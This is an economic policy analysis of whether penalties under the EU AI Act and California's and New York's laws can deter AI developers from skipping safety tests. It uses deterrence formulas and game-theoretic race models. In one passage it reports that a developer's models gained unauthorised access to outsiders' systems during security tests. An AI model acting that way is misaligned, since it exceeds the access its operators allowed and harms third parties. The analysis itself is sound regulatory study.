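Anthropic's 2025 turnover comes from Dina and OpenAI's from Zitron (2026), *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Anthropic's annualised figure is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. OpenAI's $50 billion is a run rate for the end of November, taken from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates the number, and four times its third-quarter revenue would be only $40 billion.

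Applying the 3% to annualised revenue would overstate Anthropic's maximum fine in December 2026 by a factor of almost 15. The error shrinks in January, when 2026 becomes the preceding year. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.3 billion, so if the fourth quarter only matches the third, its turnover for the year will be about $50 billion and its cap will rise elevenfold in January, to about $1.5 billion.

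Profit would not give a regulator a more useful base for fining OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its turnover, and made an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss of $8.1 billion that year, then an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $567 million in the third. A fine tied to profit could be large or zero depending on which quarter the regulator picked.

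### Adding other losses

The previous section adjusted Becker's condition for late payment. A fuller version also counts everything else that a breach might cost:

p × F / (1 + r)^t + q × L ≥ G

The first term is the discounted expected penalty, as before. In the second, L is the present value of losses other than the fine, such as damages, cancelled contracts or a ban on selling the model, and q is the probability of suffering them. This probability differs from that of a fine because customers can leave after a newspaper report, before a regulator has proved a violation.

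For the four-week head start, G is $790 million. Suppose an incident exposes the breach, so that p is 19.7%, the estimate from the previous section, and the developer pays the maximum $1.5 billion after five years. At a 10% return, the fine's expected cost today is about $183 million. The other losses would have to make up the remaining $607 million. If q is 20%, L must be at least $3 billion, which is roughly what a company of Anthropic's size would lose, net of computing costs, if it made no sales worldwide for a month.

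Other losses could easily exceed the fine, but they are hard to predict. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. Investors still bought the shares at $5 above the top of the expected range, though they might have paid more if the incidents had never happened. Poor quality may cost a developer more than poor safety does. Forlini, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's run rate was about 20% below its expectations, partly because of the cool reception for its latest model. That is a shortfall of some $12 billion a year.

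### The share of a company's value that a fine can protect

A simpler form of the condition helps when the gain comes mainly through the company's value. Let V be that value, T the turnover, c the cap as a fraction of turnover, and b the gain as a fraction of V, so that G = b × V. The largest possible expected penalty is p × c × T. Leaving aside delay and other losses, the fine can deter the breach only if p × c × T ≥ b × V, or

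b ≤ p × c × T / V

With a 3% cap, a 50% chance of paying the fine and a company worth 20 times its turnover, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.03 / 20, or 0.075%. A breach that adds more than that to the company's value is profitable on average, even if the regulator imposes the maximum fine. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Largest gain the fine can deter, as a share of company value |
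|---|---|
| None | 0.075% |
| Chance of paying 19.7% (breach exposed by an incident) | 0.030% |
| Chance of paying 2.1% (quiet breach) | 0.003% |
| Cap of 4%, as in the GDPR | 0.10% |
| Cap of 10%, as in EU cartel law | 0.25% |
| Company worth 5 times its turnover | 0.30% |
| Company worth 100 times its turnover | 0.015% |
| Payment after five years, at a 10% return | 0.047% |

None of these changes brings the figure near 1%. The cap would have to be 40% of turnover to deter a breach that raises the company's value by 1%, with the other inputs as in the first row.

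A developer that skips a test saves the same amount on wages and computing whatever its share price, but the value of its head start may be related to that price. A high ratio of value to turnover means that investors expect most of the company's profits to come in later years, and a lead over rivals might increase those profits. What the formula implies for a particular breach therefore depends on how much of the developer's gain comes from the head start.

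The next table applies it to the two developers, still assuming a 50% chance of paying the fine. The table values Anthropic at $1.75 trillion, its market value at the close of its first day of trading. OpenAI has no public share price, so the table uses $908 billion, the value implied by private trades in July 2026, according to *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI's 2026 turnover is an assumption consistent with its third-quarter turnover and its run rate.

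| Developer and reference year | Turnover | Maximum fine | Value divided by turnover | Largest gain the fine can deter | Same, as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $138 million | 380 | $69 million | 0.004% |
| Anthropic, 2026 (estimate) | $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 35 | $750 million | 0.043% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $392 million | 69 | $196 million | 0.022% |
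| OpenAI, 2026 (assumed) | $35 billion | $1.05 billion | 26 | $525 million | 0.058% |

The percentages in the last column change with each company's valuation. On 4 December Anthropic's stock stood 45% above its offer price, which valued the company at about $2.2 trillion and lowered its 2026 percentage from 0.043% to 0.035%. OpenAI is now seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes. If investors accept it, OpenAI's percentages will fall by more than a quarter. The dollar amounts do not depend on valuation, and they are the safer guide when a regulator can estimate the gain directly.

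The largest fine on Anthropic's estimated 2026 turnover would be $1.5 billion, about what Anthropic raised from the last dollar of its offer price. With a 50% chance of having to pay, that fine could deter a gain of up to $750 million, slightly less than the $790 million gain here. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, so its maximum fine on 2025 turnover would equal about three days of that cash use.

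### When detection is uncertain

When an offender might escape, the fine must rise to 1/p times the gain, or more if payment comes late. For the $790 million head start and a company with $50 billion of turnover, the fine needed to deter is as follows:

| Chance of paying | Fine needed if paid at once | Share of turnover | Fine needed if paid after five years | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
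| 50% | $1.6 billion | 3.2% | $2.5 billion | 5.1% |
| 19.7% | $4.0 billion | 8.0% | $6.5 billion | 12.9% |
| 2.1% | $37.6 billion | 75% | $60.6 billion | 121% |

Every fine in the table exceeds a 3% cap, and a "deterrence multiplier" like the European Data Protection Board's could not raise a fine above that cap.

A capped fine can work only if the probability of payment is at least G / (c × T), the developer's gain divided by the maximum fine. If the maximum is $1.5 billion, the chance of payment must be at least 10% for a gain of $150 million and 50% for a gain of $750 million. Once the gain passes $1.5 billion, the required probability is above 100%, so no amount of spending on inspectors or whistleblowers will make the fine sufficient. A drafter choosing between a higher cap and a better-funded regulator could start by asking whether the likely gains exceed the maximum fine.

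### Coffee's deterrence trap

Even without the cap, a company's resources would limit the deterrent effect of fines. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, pointed out in *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (1981) that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company with $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8% chance of being caught. The fine must be $12.5 million to deter it, which is more than the company has. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. The lower the chance of detection, the larger the fine must be, and once the fine exceeds what the company can pay, threatening a larger one adds no deterrence.

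The largest AI developers are far from that limit. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, and then raised most of the $119.5 billion from its share sales. Someone familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. A fine of $1.5 billion would be about 1% of Anthropic's September total. The AI Act's cap, which legislators can change, therefore limits the fine long before the trap would.

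Cash on hand overstates what a developer can spare. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing, and a fine that forced it to break those contracts could ruin it. It could not pay a fine out of its $1.75 trillion market value either, because most of that value reflects expected future profits, and a fine large enough to threaten those profits would also reduce the value. Coffee warned that very large fines fall on workers, customers and small shareholders who had no part in the offence, and that judges who see this become reluctant to impose such fines.

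The trap is a more immediate problem for a young developer with a high value and hardly any sales. A start-up might have €10 million of turnover, €2 billion in cash and a valuation of €20 billion. Three per cent of its turnover is €300,000, so the AI Act's fixed sum of €15 million sets the maximum fine. At a 50% chance of paying, that fine can deter gains of up to €7.5 million, or 0.0375% of the company's value. If an early release would raise that value by 5%, or €1 billion, and the chance of paying were one in ten, the fine would have to be €10 billion to deter it, which is five times the start-up's cash. Raising the fixed sum from €15 million to €2 billion would strengthen deterrence a great deal, but the fine would still be far too small to deter this release.

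A start-up close to failure is even harder to deter. If it will run out of money in three months unless it launches, its owners will get nothing by obeying the rule. If they break it and the launch succeeds, they will have a valuable company, less a fine. If the launch fails, they will be no worse off than if they had obeyed. They will therefore launch if the fine is smaller than the value they hope to create.

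### Shavell's judgment-proof offender

A related problem arises when a company is liable for harm that exceeds its assets. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company with $1 million that might cause $10 million of damage is judgment-proof for $9 million of it. The company can lose only $1 million, so it takes precautions as though the damage were $1 million.

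Even the richest AI developer could be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm it causes. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. But the shareholders of a company worth $1.75 trillion can lose only that much, so their expected loss is $175 million.

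Shavell found that the form of the rule matters, and his result favours penalties for breaking a duty. Suppose a $100 million test would halve the risk. For society it is a bargain, since it prevents $500 million of expected damage. Compare two rules:

- **The company pays for any damage, even if it was careful.** The test halves its expected loss, which saves it $87.5 million. The test costs more than that, so the company skips it.
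- **The company pays only if it skipped the test.** Running the test removes its whole expected loss of $175 million, so it runs the test.

The advantage disappears if the test costs $200 million. The company would then skip it under both rules, even though the test would still be worth its cost to society. A fine for skipping the test can partly correct this, because the regulator can impose it without waiting for the damage, while the company still exists and can pay.

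This only works if the regulator finds the breach in time. The previous section estimated a 2.1% chance of a fine for a quiet breach and a 19.7% chance for one that an incident exposes. If a catastrophe destroyed the company, or the authorities that would have fined it, the chance would be zero. Suppose that after a skipped test there is a 94% chance that nothing visible happens, a 5% chance of a limited incident and a 1% chance of such a catastrophe. The overall chance of a fine is then 3%. If the chance of catastrophe rises to 10%, and the chance that nothing visible happens falls to 85%, the overall chance of a fine drops to 2.8%, so the expected fine falls slightly even though a catastrophe is ten times as likely.

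Regulators cannot rely on larger fines after a catastrophe, because nobody may be left to collect them. They have to look for breaches before a catastrophe happens and base each fine on the risk the developer created.

### How a revenue-based fine changes behaviour

Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo showed that a fine on revenue also distorts how a firm behaves once it has decided to offend. A cartel that expects to lose a share of its sales revenue reacts as it would to a sales tax and raises its price above the monopoly level. If an AI developer in the same position expects to lose a fraction φ of its revenue, spends k to serve each unit and faces demand with a constant price elasticity, its most profitable price is proportional to k / (1 − φ).

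With a 3% cap and a 50% chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine as a share of turnover (φ) is 1.5%, and the price rises by about 1.5%, which few customers would notice. If legislators adopted the 40% cap derived from the share formula, φ would be 20% and the price would rise by 25%. The present AI Act fine is too small to distort prices much, but a turnover-linked fine large enough to deter valuable breaches would distort them unless the company obeyed the rule and so avoided the fine.

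An AI developer also has cheaper ways to lower its turnover than raising prices. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Under accounting rules, whether a company's turnover from such sales includes the customer's whole payment or only the part the company keeps can depend on the terms of the contract. A developer that redrafted those terms might reduce its turnover, and the cap on its fine, without losing a customer.

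More seriously for safety, a developer can profit from a model without selling it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. An untested model that does research inside the company may add nothing to turnover for a year or more, but if investors learn of its results, they raise the company's value at once. In the share formula, T then stays the same while V rises, so the fine deters less when the model is most valuable to its owner.

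The cap's bias against diversified companies is very large among AI developers. For skipping the same test, Anthropic's maximum fine would be $138 million based on its 2025 turnover, less than a sixtieth of the €9 billion Christoph gives for Google's parent. Google may well gain more from releasing a model early, because it can put the model into products that billions of people already use, so there is some case for giving it a higher cap. But the difference between the two caps isn't based on the size of that advantage.

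### Fixed penalties in California and New York

Two American states cap penalties at fixed amounts instead of linking them to turnover. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own published safety framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). New York's RAISE Act covers much the same breaches, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

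California and New York both started with higher maximum fines. Amendments lowered SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Both laws use turnover only to decide who counts as a large developer, with the threshold set at $500 million a year.

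With a fixed maximum K, the share formula becomes p × K / V. At an even chance of paying, the test gives these results for a company worth $1.75 trillion:

| Maximum penalty | Largest gain it can deter | Share of company value | Time to earn the penalty at Anthropic's third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $500,000 | 0.00003% | 8 minutes |
| $3 million | $1.5 million | 0.00009% | 23 minutes |
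| $10 million (California's earlier proposal) | $5 million | 0.0003% | 1.3 hours |
| $30 million (New York's earlier limit) | $15 million | 0.0009% | 3.9 hours |

Neither the present penalties nor the earlier, higher ones could deter a developer from seeking the $790 million head start. A fixed fine also becomes less of a burden as a company grows. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of turnover for a developer that has just crossed the $500 million threshold, and 0.002% for one with a turnover of $50 billion.

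New York's and California's laws both set the fine per violation, so the total depends on whether a court counts each unreported incident or ignored commitment separately. Even then, it would take about 500 violations under New York's law, or 1,500 under California's, to reach the $1.5 billion that the AI Act would allow against Anthropic in 2027.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025)). When a breach creates only a risk, Polinsky and Shavell's ideal fine depends on the expected harm. If the developer has a 50% chance of having to pay, a $1 million penalty is then enough only if the breach raised the chance of a $1 billion disaster by no more than 1 in 2,000.

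The two laws make more sense as rules about disclosure. Writing an incident report might take $20,000 of staff time, and a $1 million penalty would deter a company from skipping it to save that money even if the chance of paying were only one in 50. The penalty is far too small to deter a company that stays silent because the report would embarrass it just before a share sale. Violating the clause that requires developers to follow their own frameworks can also bring larger gains, since a developer that skipped a promised test could release its model weeks earlier. But developers write these frameworks themselves, and if the penalty were raised, many would probably promise less because breaking a promise could cost them hundreds of millions of dollars.

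### Breaches that save little

Most duties in an AI safety law do not delay a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars. For example, the AI Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation. Suppose a developer with $50 billion of turnover saves $3 million by leaving that documentation unfinished. The Commission can ask for the documents, so the chance of paying a fine might be 30%. To be a deterrent, the fine would have to be $10 million if paid at once, or about $16 million if paid after five years, which is roughly 1% of the $1.5 billion cap. The Commission could deter the breach without being severe or estimating the gain accurately.

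The cap is also high enough if the breach is much harder to detect. At the 2.1% estimated for a quiet breach, with payment after five years, the fine would have to be about $230 million, or 15% of the cap. The careless but co-operative developer in the earlier example paid 12%, so the Commission would have to be somewhat stricter, but still well within its powers.

Rushing a release can also lose a developer money. OpenAI's recent experience suggests that customers leave when they dislike a model, and a developer that skips tests may miss faults that would drive them away. Some companies also have non-financial reasons to comply. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated public purpose. This structure legally allows managers to turn down a profitable breach,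 but a legislator cannot count on every developer having it, or on managers using that freedom.

For a developer of this size, the maximum fine could deter a quiet breach only if the developer stood to gain no more than about $20 million, again assuming payment after five years. Plenty of safety work costs less than that, including documentation, record-keeping and review by outside experts. Delaying a release can quickly cost more. In the head-start example, early sales alone earned $260 million in four weeks, or about $9 million a day. On those figures, the fine could persuade the developer to run a test that delayed the release by two days but not three, even if the test itself cost nothing. A legislator can therefore make the same fine more effective by requiring tests that developers can run while they are still training the model, so that doing them properly does not postpone the launch.

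## What changes when rivals are racing

The $790 million gain from a four-week head start assumes that rivals are slower. If every developer skips the same test, none of them wins customers by being early, and a developer that runs the test alone loses customers. The amount a fine has to outweigh therefore depends on what a company expects its rivals to do. A fine that binds every developer also changes those expectations, so it may deter more than the single-firm condition suggests, while a fine that binds only some may deter less.

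### The first model of an AI race

Economists have modelled patent races since the late 1970s. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied the idea to AI. In its model, each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures how much a team minds losing.

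When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), capped at 1. If µ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, so the danger depends heavily on the winner taking nearly everything.

The model has no regulator, but it is easy to add one. Suppose each team, win or lose, expects to pay a penalty of f × (1 − s). A team that cuts safety slightly now weighs its better chance of winning against both the extra risk and the extra penalty, and the equilibrium becomes

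s = µ(1/n + f)/e

With µ and e equal to 1, full safety requires the expected penalty for abandoning safety altogether to be worth half the prize when there are two teams (f = 0.5) and four-fifths of it when there are five (f = 0.8). A turnover-based cap on fines does not rise with the prize or the number of rivals.

### A fine on both of two rivals

Suppose developers A and B each have $50 billion of turnover and must decide whether to run a required test. The table shows their profits relative to the case in which both run it, in millions of dollars, with A's first. The $790 million is the value of the head start given earlier, and the other figures are assumptions.

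| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 0, 0 | −1,300, 790 |
| **A skips** | 790, −1,300 | −100, −100 |

If only one developer tests, it loses $1.3 billion because customers leave while its computing bills stay the same. If both skip testing, neither gets a lead, and each loses $100 million on average because an accident at either would damage trust in both.

Without a fine, each rival does better by skipping testing, whatever the other does. If B tests, A earns 790 by skipping instead of 0 by testing, and if B skips, A loses 100 by skipping instead of 1,300 by testing. Both therefore skip, although they would both be better off if both tested. The next case adds a fine, due immediately, that each offender has a 50% chance of paying.

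| Fine | Share of turnover | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1.58 billion | Below 3.2% | Below $790 million | Both skip |
| $1.58 billion to $2.4 billion | 3.2% to 4.8% | $790 million to $1.2 billion | Each tests if it is confident that the other will |
| Above $2.4 billion | Above 4.8% | Above $1.2 billion | Both test |

The AI Act's 3% cap limits the fine to $1.5 billion, which is slightly too low. Both companies would skip the test and face an expected penalty of $750 million each, so the fine would cost them money without making anyone safer. At that cap, the chance of paying would have to exceed 53% to reach the middle row and 80% to reach the last.

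In the middle row, where the fine is $2 billion, each developer's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to test. A does better to test if it thinks the chance that B will skip testing is below about 51%. A regulator could help by publishing which developers have completed their tests, since each would then have less reason to fear being the only one to test.

Applying the fine to both companies lowers the gain it must outweigh from $1.2 billion to $790 million, but only because this example assumes that a company loses more by falling behind than it earns by getting ahead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a two-company game from Domingos and Han in which unsafe work raises a company's payoff by 1.4 per round whether or not its rival is safe. In such a game, the fine would have to be equally large whether it applied to one company or both.

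In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how a company's board would behave, but it suggests that a penalty large enough to deter the leader may be too small to deter a company trying to catch up.

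### Rivals outside the regulator's reach

If the regulator can fine only A, B still does better by skipping testing, whatever A does, so A has to assume B will skip. A then loses $1.3 billion if it tests and expects to lose $1.1 billion, including the fine, if it skips. A therefore skips too, and the $2 billion fine that could have kept both companies testing no longer deters it.

A fine above $2.4 billion would make A test its model. B would then gain $790 million at A's expense, and one untested model would reach the market instead of two. The danger would not necessarily fall by half, because the customers who leave A would be using B's untested model.

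A could also leave the jurisdiction. It would avoid the fine and could skip the test, but would lose the profit it makes there. In this example, A would rather leave than test if that profit were below $1.2 billion. The size of the market therefore limits what a fine can achieve, whatever percentage the law sets. A small country that copied or doubled the AI Act's fines might mainly persuade developers not to sell there.

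Some companies are outside a regulator's jurisdiction. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines rules for models already in use, points out that a national regulator binds foreign providers only if they sell or operate in its territory. A determined company can also move the computers that run its model to another country.

This is less of a problem for the largest developers in the EU, because the AI Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market wherever they are based. American rivals that all sell there face the same cap in percentage terms. The problem is harder when a rival in China competes elsewhere and has no European business, though that rival may face rules of its own. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, requiring security assessments and content reviews before release, and that analysts there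 warned the rules might slow Chinese companies more than Western ones.

Those rules reduce A's disadvantage only if they delay its rival too. The rival's content review doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, but if it takes as long as A's testing, A loses fewer customers by testing. A's decision also depends on what it believes about its rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about governments, which may have to choose between speed and safety, particularly if they think other countries are not adopting comparable measures.

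### When a large fine keeps developers away

A developer that intends to obey the law may still stay away if it fears that the regulator will fine it by mistake. Let p be the chance that a cheating developer pays and m the chance that an honest one does. If cheating gains G, obeying is the better choice when

(p − m) × F > G

If an honest developer expects a profit of R from the market after paying for its tests, it enters when

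R > m × F

Suppose cheating gains a developer $790 million, a cheater has a 50% chance of being fined, and an honest developer has a 5% chance of being fined by mistake. The fine must then exceed $1.76 billion to deter cheating. If the market is worth $600 million to an honest developer, the fine must also stay below $12 billion to keep that developer in the market, so a wide range of fines would work. But if the market is worth only $60 million, the upper limit falls to $1.2 billion, and no fine can both deter cheating and keep the honest developer in the market.

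A larger fine deters cheating but discourages joining. Better detection lowers the minimum fine without affecting honest companies, and fewer mistakes both strengthen deterrence and make companies more willing to join. A vague duty makes mistakes more likely, because a developer can run every test it believes the law requires and still be found in breach when experts disagree. If m rises to 20% in the example with the larger market, the workable range shrinks to between $2.6 billion and $3 billion. A regulator would need to know the companies' gains and its own error rate very accurately to choose a fine in that range.

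The upper limit also rises if membership is worth more. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), laboratories pay a fee to share computing power and data through an intermediary, and any that cheat risk losing access to later deals. Exclusion can deter cheating as a fine would, but only if the deals are valuable enough to attract the laboratories.

### Penalties that slow a developer down

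*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which the penalty delays the offender. Two teams compete over many rounds. A safe team pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves faster. Both earn a little income along the way, and the first to finish wins a large prize. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The teams tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best strategy.

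If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, unsafe work spreads whenever the chance of disaster is below about 78%. Yet the teams would do better collectively by working safely once the chance exceeds 33%. There is a case for intervening when the chance is between those figures. Safe teams can intervene by slowing an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it or refusing to work with it, though this also slows them somewhat. In this range, stronger slowing generally leads to more safety. Below 33%, highly effective slowing suppresses risk-taking that is worthwhile under the model's assumptions.

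Han and colleagues also tested a version in which unsafe teams are sometimes caught and lose everything they earned in that round, and their results did not change. In their main example, the prize is worth 100 for each round of a safe race, while the teams share an income of only 4 per round, so confiscating that income hardly affects the decision. This penalty is the closest that any of these models comes to a turnover-linked fine, since a developer's turnover during the race is like the income from each round. That turnover may be tiny compared with what the developer hopes to win. Confiscation would matter more if the prize were smaller or the winner had to share it.

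Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, added regulators who may catch unsafe companies and slow them to a fraction of the safe speed. Companies know how good the regulator is before they choose whether to act safely. A regulator needs a harsh penalty if it rarely catches anyone, but can be lenient if it usually does. When the penalty halved a company's speed relative to safe rivals, a detection rate of about 60% brought companies' choices closest to what was best for society. That rate is far above the earlier estimates of a 2.1% chance of paying a fine for a quiet breach and 19.7% for an exposed one.

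The detection rate may not stay at the level a legislator wants, either. In a model by Bova and colleagues, private inspectors who earn money only by catching offenders stop investing in detection once companies behave safely. The companies notice and go back to unsafe work. Paying inspectors steadily and taking the money back when they missed a breach worked much better.

### When a disaster would hit every developer

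In the evolutionary model, a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a disaster that ruins both players, who are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AI is safe, and the winner gets its full value, V. Otherwise each player loses D.

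- **The leader's payoff:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **The follower's payoff:** −(1 − π)D

Both lines include the expected loss from disaster, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

For example, suppose V is $100 billion, π is 90%, D is $2 trillion and I is $20 billion. The leader expects to lose $130 billion and the follower $200 billion, so each wants to lead. Deployment would be profitable for the leader only if V exceeded $244 billion, but the race begins once V passes $22 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A larger D widens this range because it raises the V at which deployment becomes profitable but not the V at which racing starts.

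Tan proposes a liability that only the leader pays. It must be 2D, here $4 trillion, to make the leader wait as long as the two players' joint interest requires. Tan calls this the double liability rule. A liability of D would stop the leader from deploying at an expected loss to itself, and the other D accounts for its rival's loss. Including harm to everyone else would raise the figure further. Tan admits that nobody could put up 2D as collateral, but notes that any smaller amount still raises the value at which the leader deploys.

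The collateral could be much smaller than Tan's formula suggests. The formula assumes that a company pays only if its AI proves unsafe, which has a 10% chance here. But Tan proposes that a company should forfeit the collateral if it deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. If forfeiture is certain, penalising the breach instead of the disaster reduces the collateral needed to 2(1 − π)D, or $400 billion. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would still have to put up eight times that turnover.

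A developer can make the problem worse by believing its AI is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and the rival's only 80%, letting the rival win adds $200 billion to its expected loss from disaster. A fine then has to outweigh both the commercial gain from winning and what the developer sees as a duty to win.

Tan's result depends on two assumptions that are both open to doubt. The first is that the winner takes everything. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries in which the winner's advantage can be adjusted. By default, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing country wins. If the countries are equally matched and one can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 75% by racing while the other holds back, it gains from racing only if the loser would get less than 55% of what the winner gets. This calculation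 counts a catastrophe as worth zero.

The other assumption is that if one player waits, its rival deploys an equally dangerous AI anyway. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) doesn't include a fine, but it lets two firms keep adjusting their speed in response to each other. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and once the leading AI model gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits.

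Fudenberg and Koh's result contradicts Tan's. When the risk is low, firms race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or hold back together, and when it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that slows down under these conditions can reduce the danger it faces. Tan's assumption fits the last weeks before a release, when a rival's model is ready to launch. Fudenberg and Koh's seems more realistic over several years, when companies can watch and respond to each other. They note that the heads of several leading American developers publicly supported slowing down in September 2026, though a company gives up little by saying so.

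Secrecy weakens this kind of restraint. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, and in the intermediate range a long enough delay makes joint restraint impossible. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that openness can increase the danger. With two teams and the values used above, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when teams know each other's capabilities. But teams in their model choose only once, whereas real developers can respond to what they learn about a rival. A fine for concealing an internal model may therefore help to slow a race, even if the fine for skipping a test is too small to deter firms from doing so.

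### Developers and the companies that build on their models

A penalty on one company can also change what its supplier does. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a developer that makes a general model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. The two companies share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both, with a penalty so severe that neither company ever chooses to pay it.

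In the paper's basic example, the developer and the specialist each contribute 0.25 units of safety when there is no rule, so the finished product has 0.5. If a rule requires 0.4 in the finished product but binds only the specialist, the developer can contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist then supplies exactly 0.4, leaving the product less safe than it was without the rule. If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1.0 in the finished product, safety is double its level without a rule and both companies earn more, because neither can leave the work to the other.

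"Weak" here means a low standard, not a small fine. The AI Act reduces the risk of this kind of backfiring because it places duties on both model developers and providers of AI systems, but a law that regulated only the final product could backfire in this way.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found no such backfiring. In Tsoy's model, several specialists compete and bargain over what they pay the developer, and the formula for the cost of safety is different. Higher fines for accidents increase investment in safety but reduce profits, and very strict safety requirements can drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result applies better to a chatbot that gives bad legal advice than to a model that could help someone make a weapon.

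### How strong a penalty should be

The models differ most on whether a penalty can be too strong. Han and colleagues, Bova and colleagues, and Tsoy all find that it can, because it slows useful work or drives companies away. Tan argues that it may be better to set the penalty too high than too low, because delaying AGI for too long does limited and recoverable harm, whereas deploying it too early could mean losing everything.

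Much of this disagreement comes from whose losses each model includes. If a disaster hurts only the company that caused it, as in Han and colleagues' model, that company already has some reason to be careful, and a harsh penalty can easily go too far. When Bova and colleagues added large harms to outsiders, they found that over-regulation was no longer an important concern. The case for a harsh penalty is therefore stronger than the evolutionary results first suggest when an AI system could kill many people who never bought it.

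Counting more victims doesn't make companies less likely to leave, though. In the two-firm example, the fine has to exceed $2.4 billion to make A test when the regulator can't fine B, and at that level A stays only if the market is worth at least $1.2 billion to it. A regulator in a large market can meet both conditions. One in a smaller market would probably have to agree on a common fine with other countries, so that a developer can't avoid the test by leaving one of them.

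## What happened where such fines were used

In the models of racing developers, companies are assumed to take more care when the expected penalty rises. British courts and European data protection authorities have used turnover-linked fines for long enough that this assumption can be compared with experience. Court records can show whether fines went up, but it is much harder to establish whether companies behaved better, because many other things affect how safely a company works.

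### Fines for large companies after 2016

The Sentencing Council assessed its guideline in 2019. It compared organisations that HSE had prosecuted in the 16 months from July 2014 with those prosecuted in the 16 months from February 2016, when the guideline came into force, and looked up their turnover at Companies House, the national register of companies. It left out the three months in between, when judges might already have been consulting the published text. The comparison covers 161 cases before the guideline and 129 after.

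| Turnover | Median fine before | Median fine after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £10 million | £20,100 | £45,200 | 2.2 times |
| £10 million to £50 million | £20,000 | £100,000 | 5 times |
| £50 million and over | £25,000 | £370,800 | 15 times |

The median fine for the largest companies was a quarter higher than for the smallest before the guideline and eight times as high afterwards. The Council had intended to widen this gap, but it had not expected the smallest companies' fines to double.

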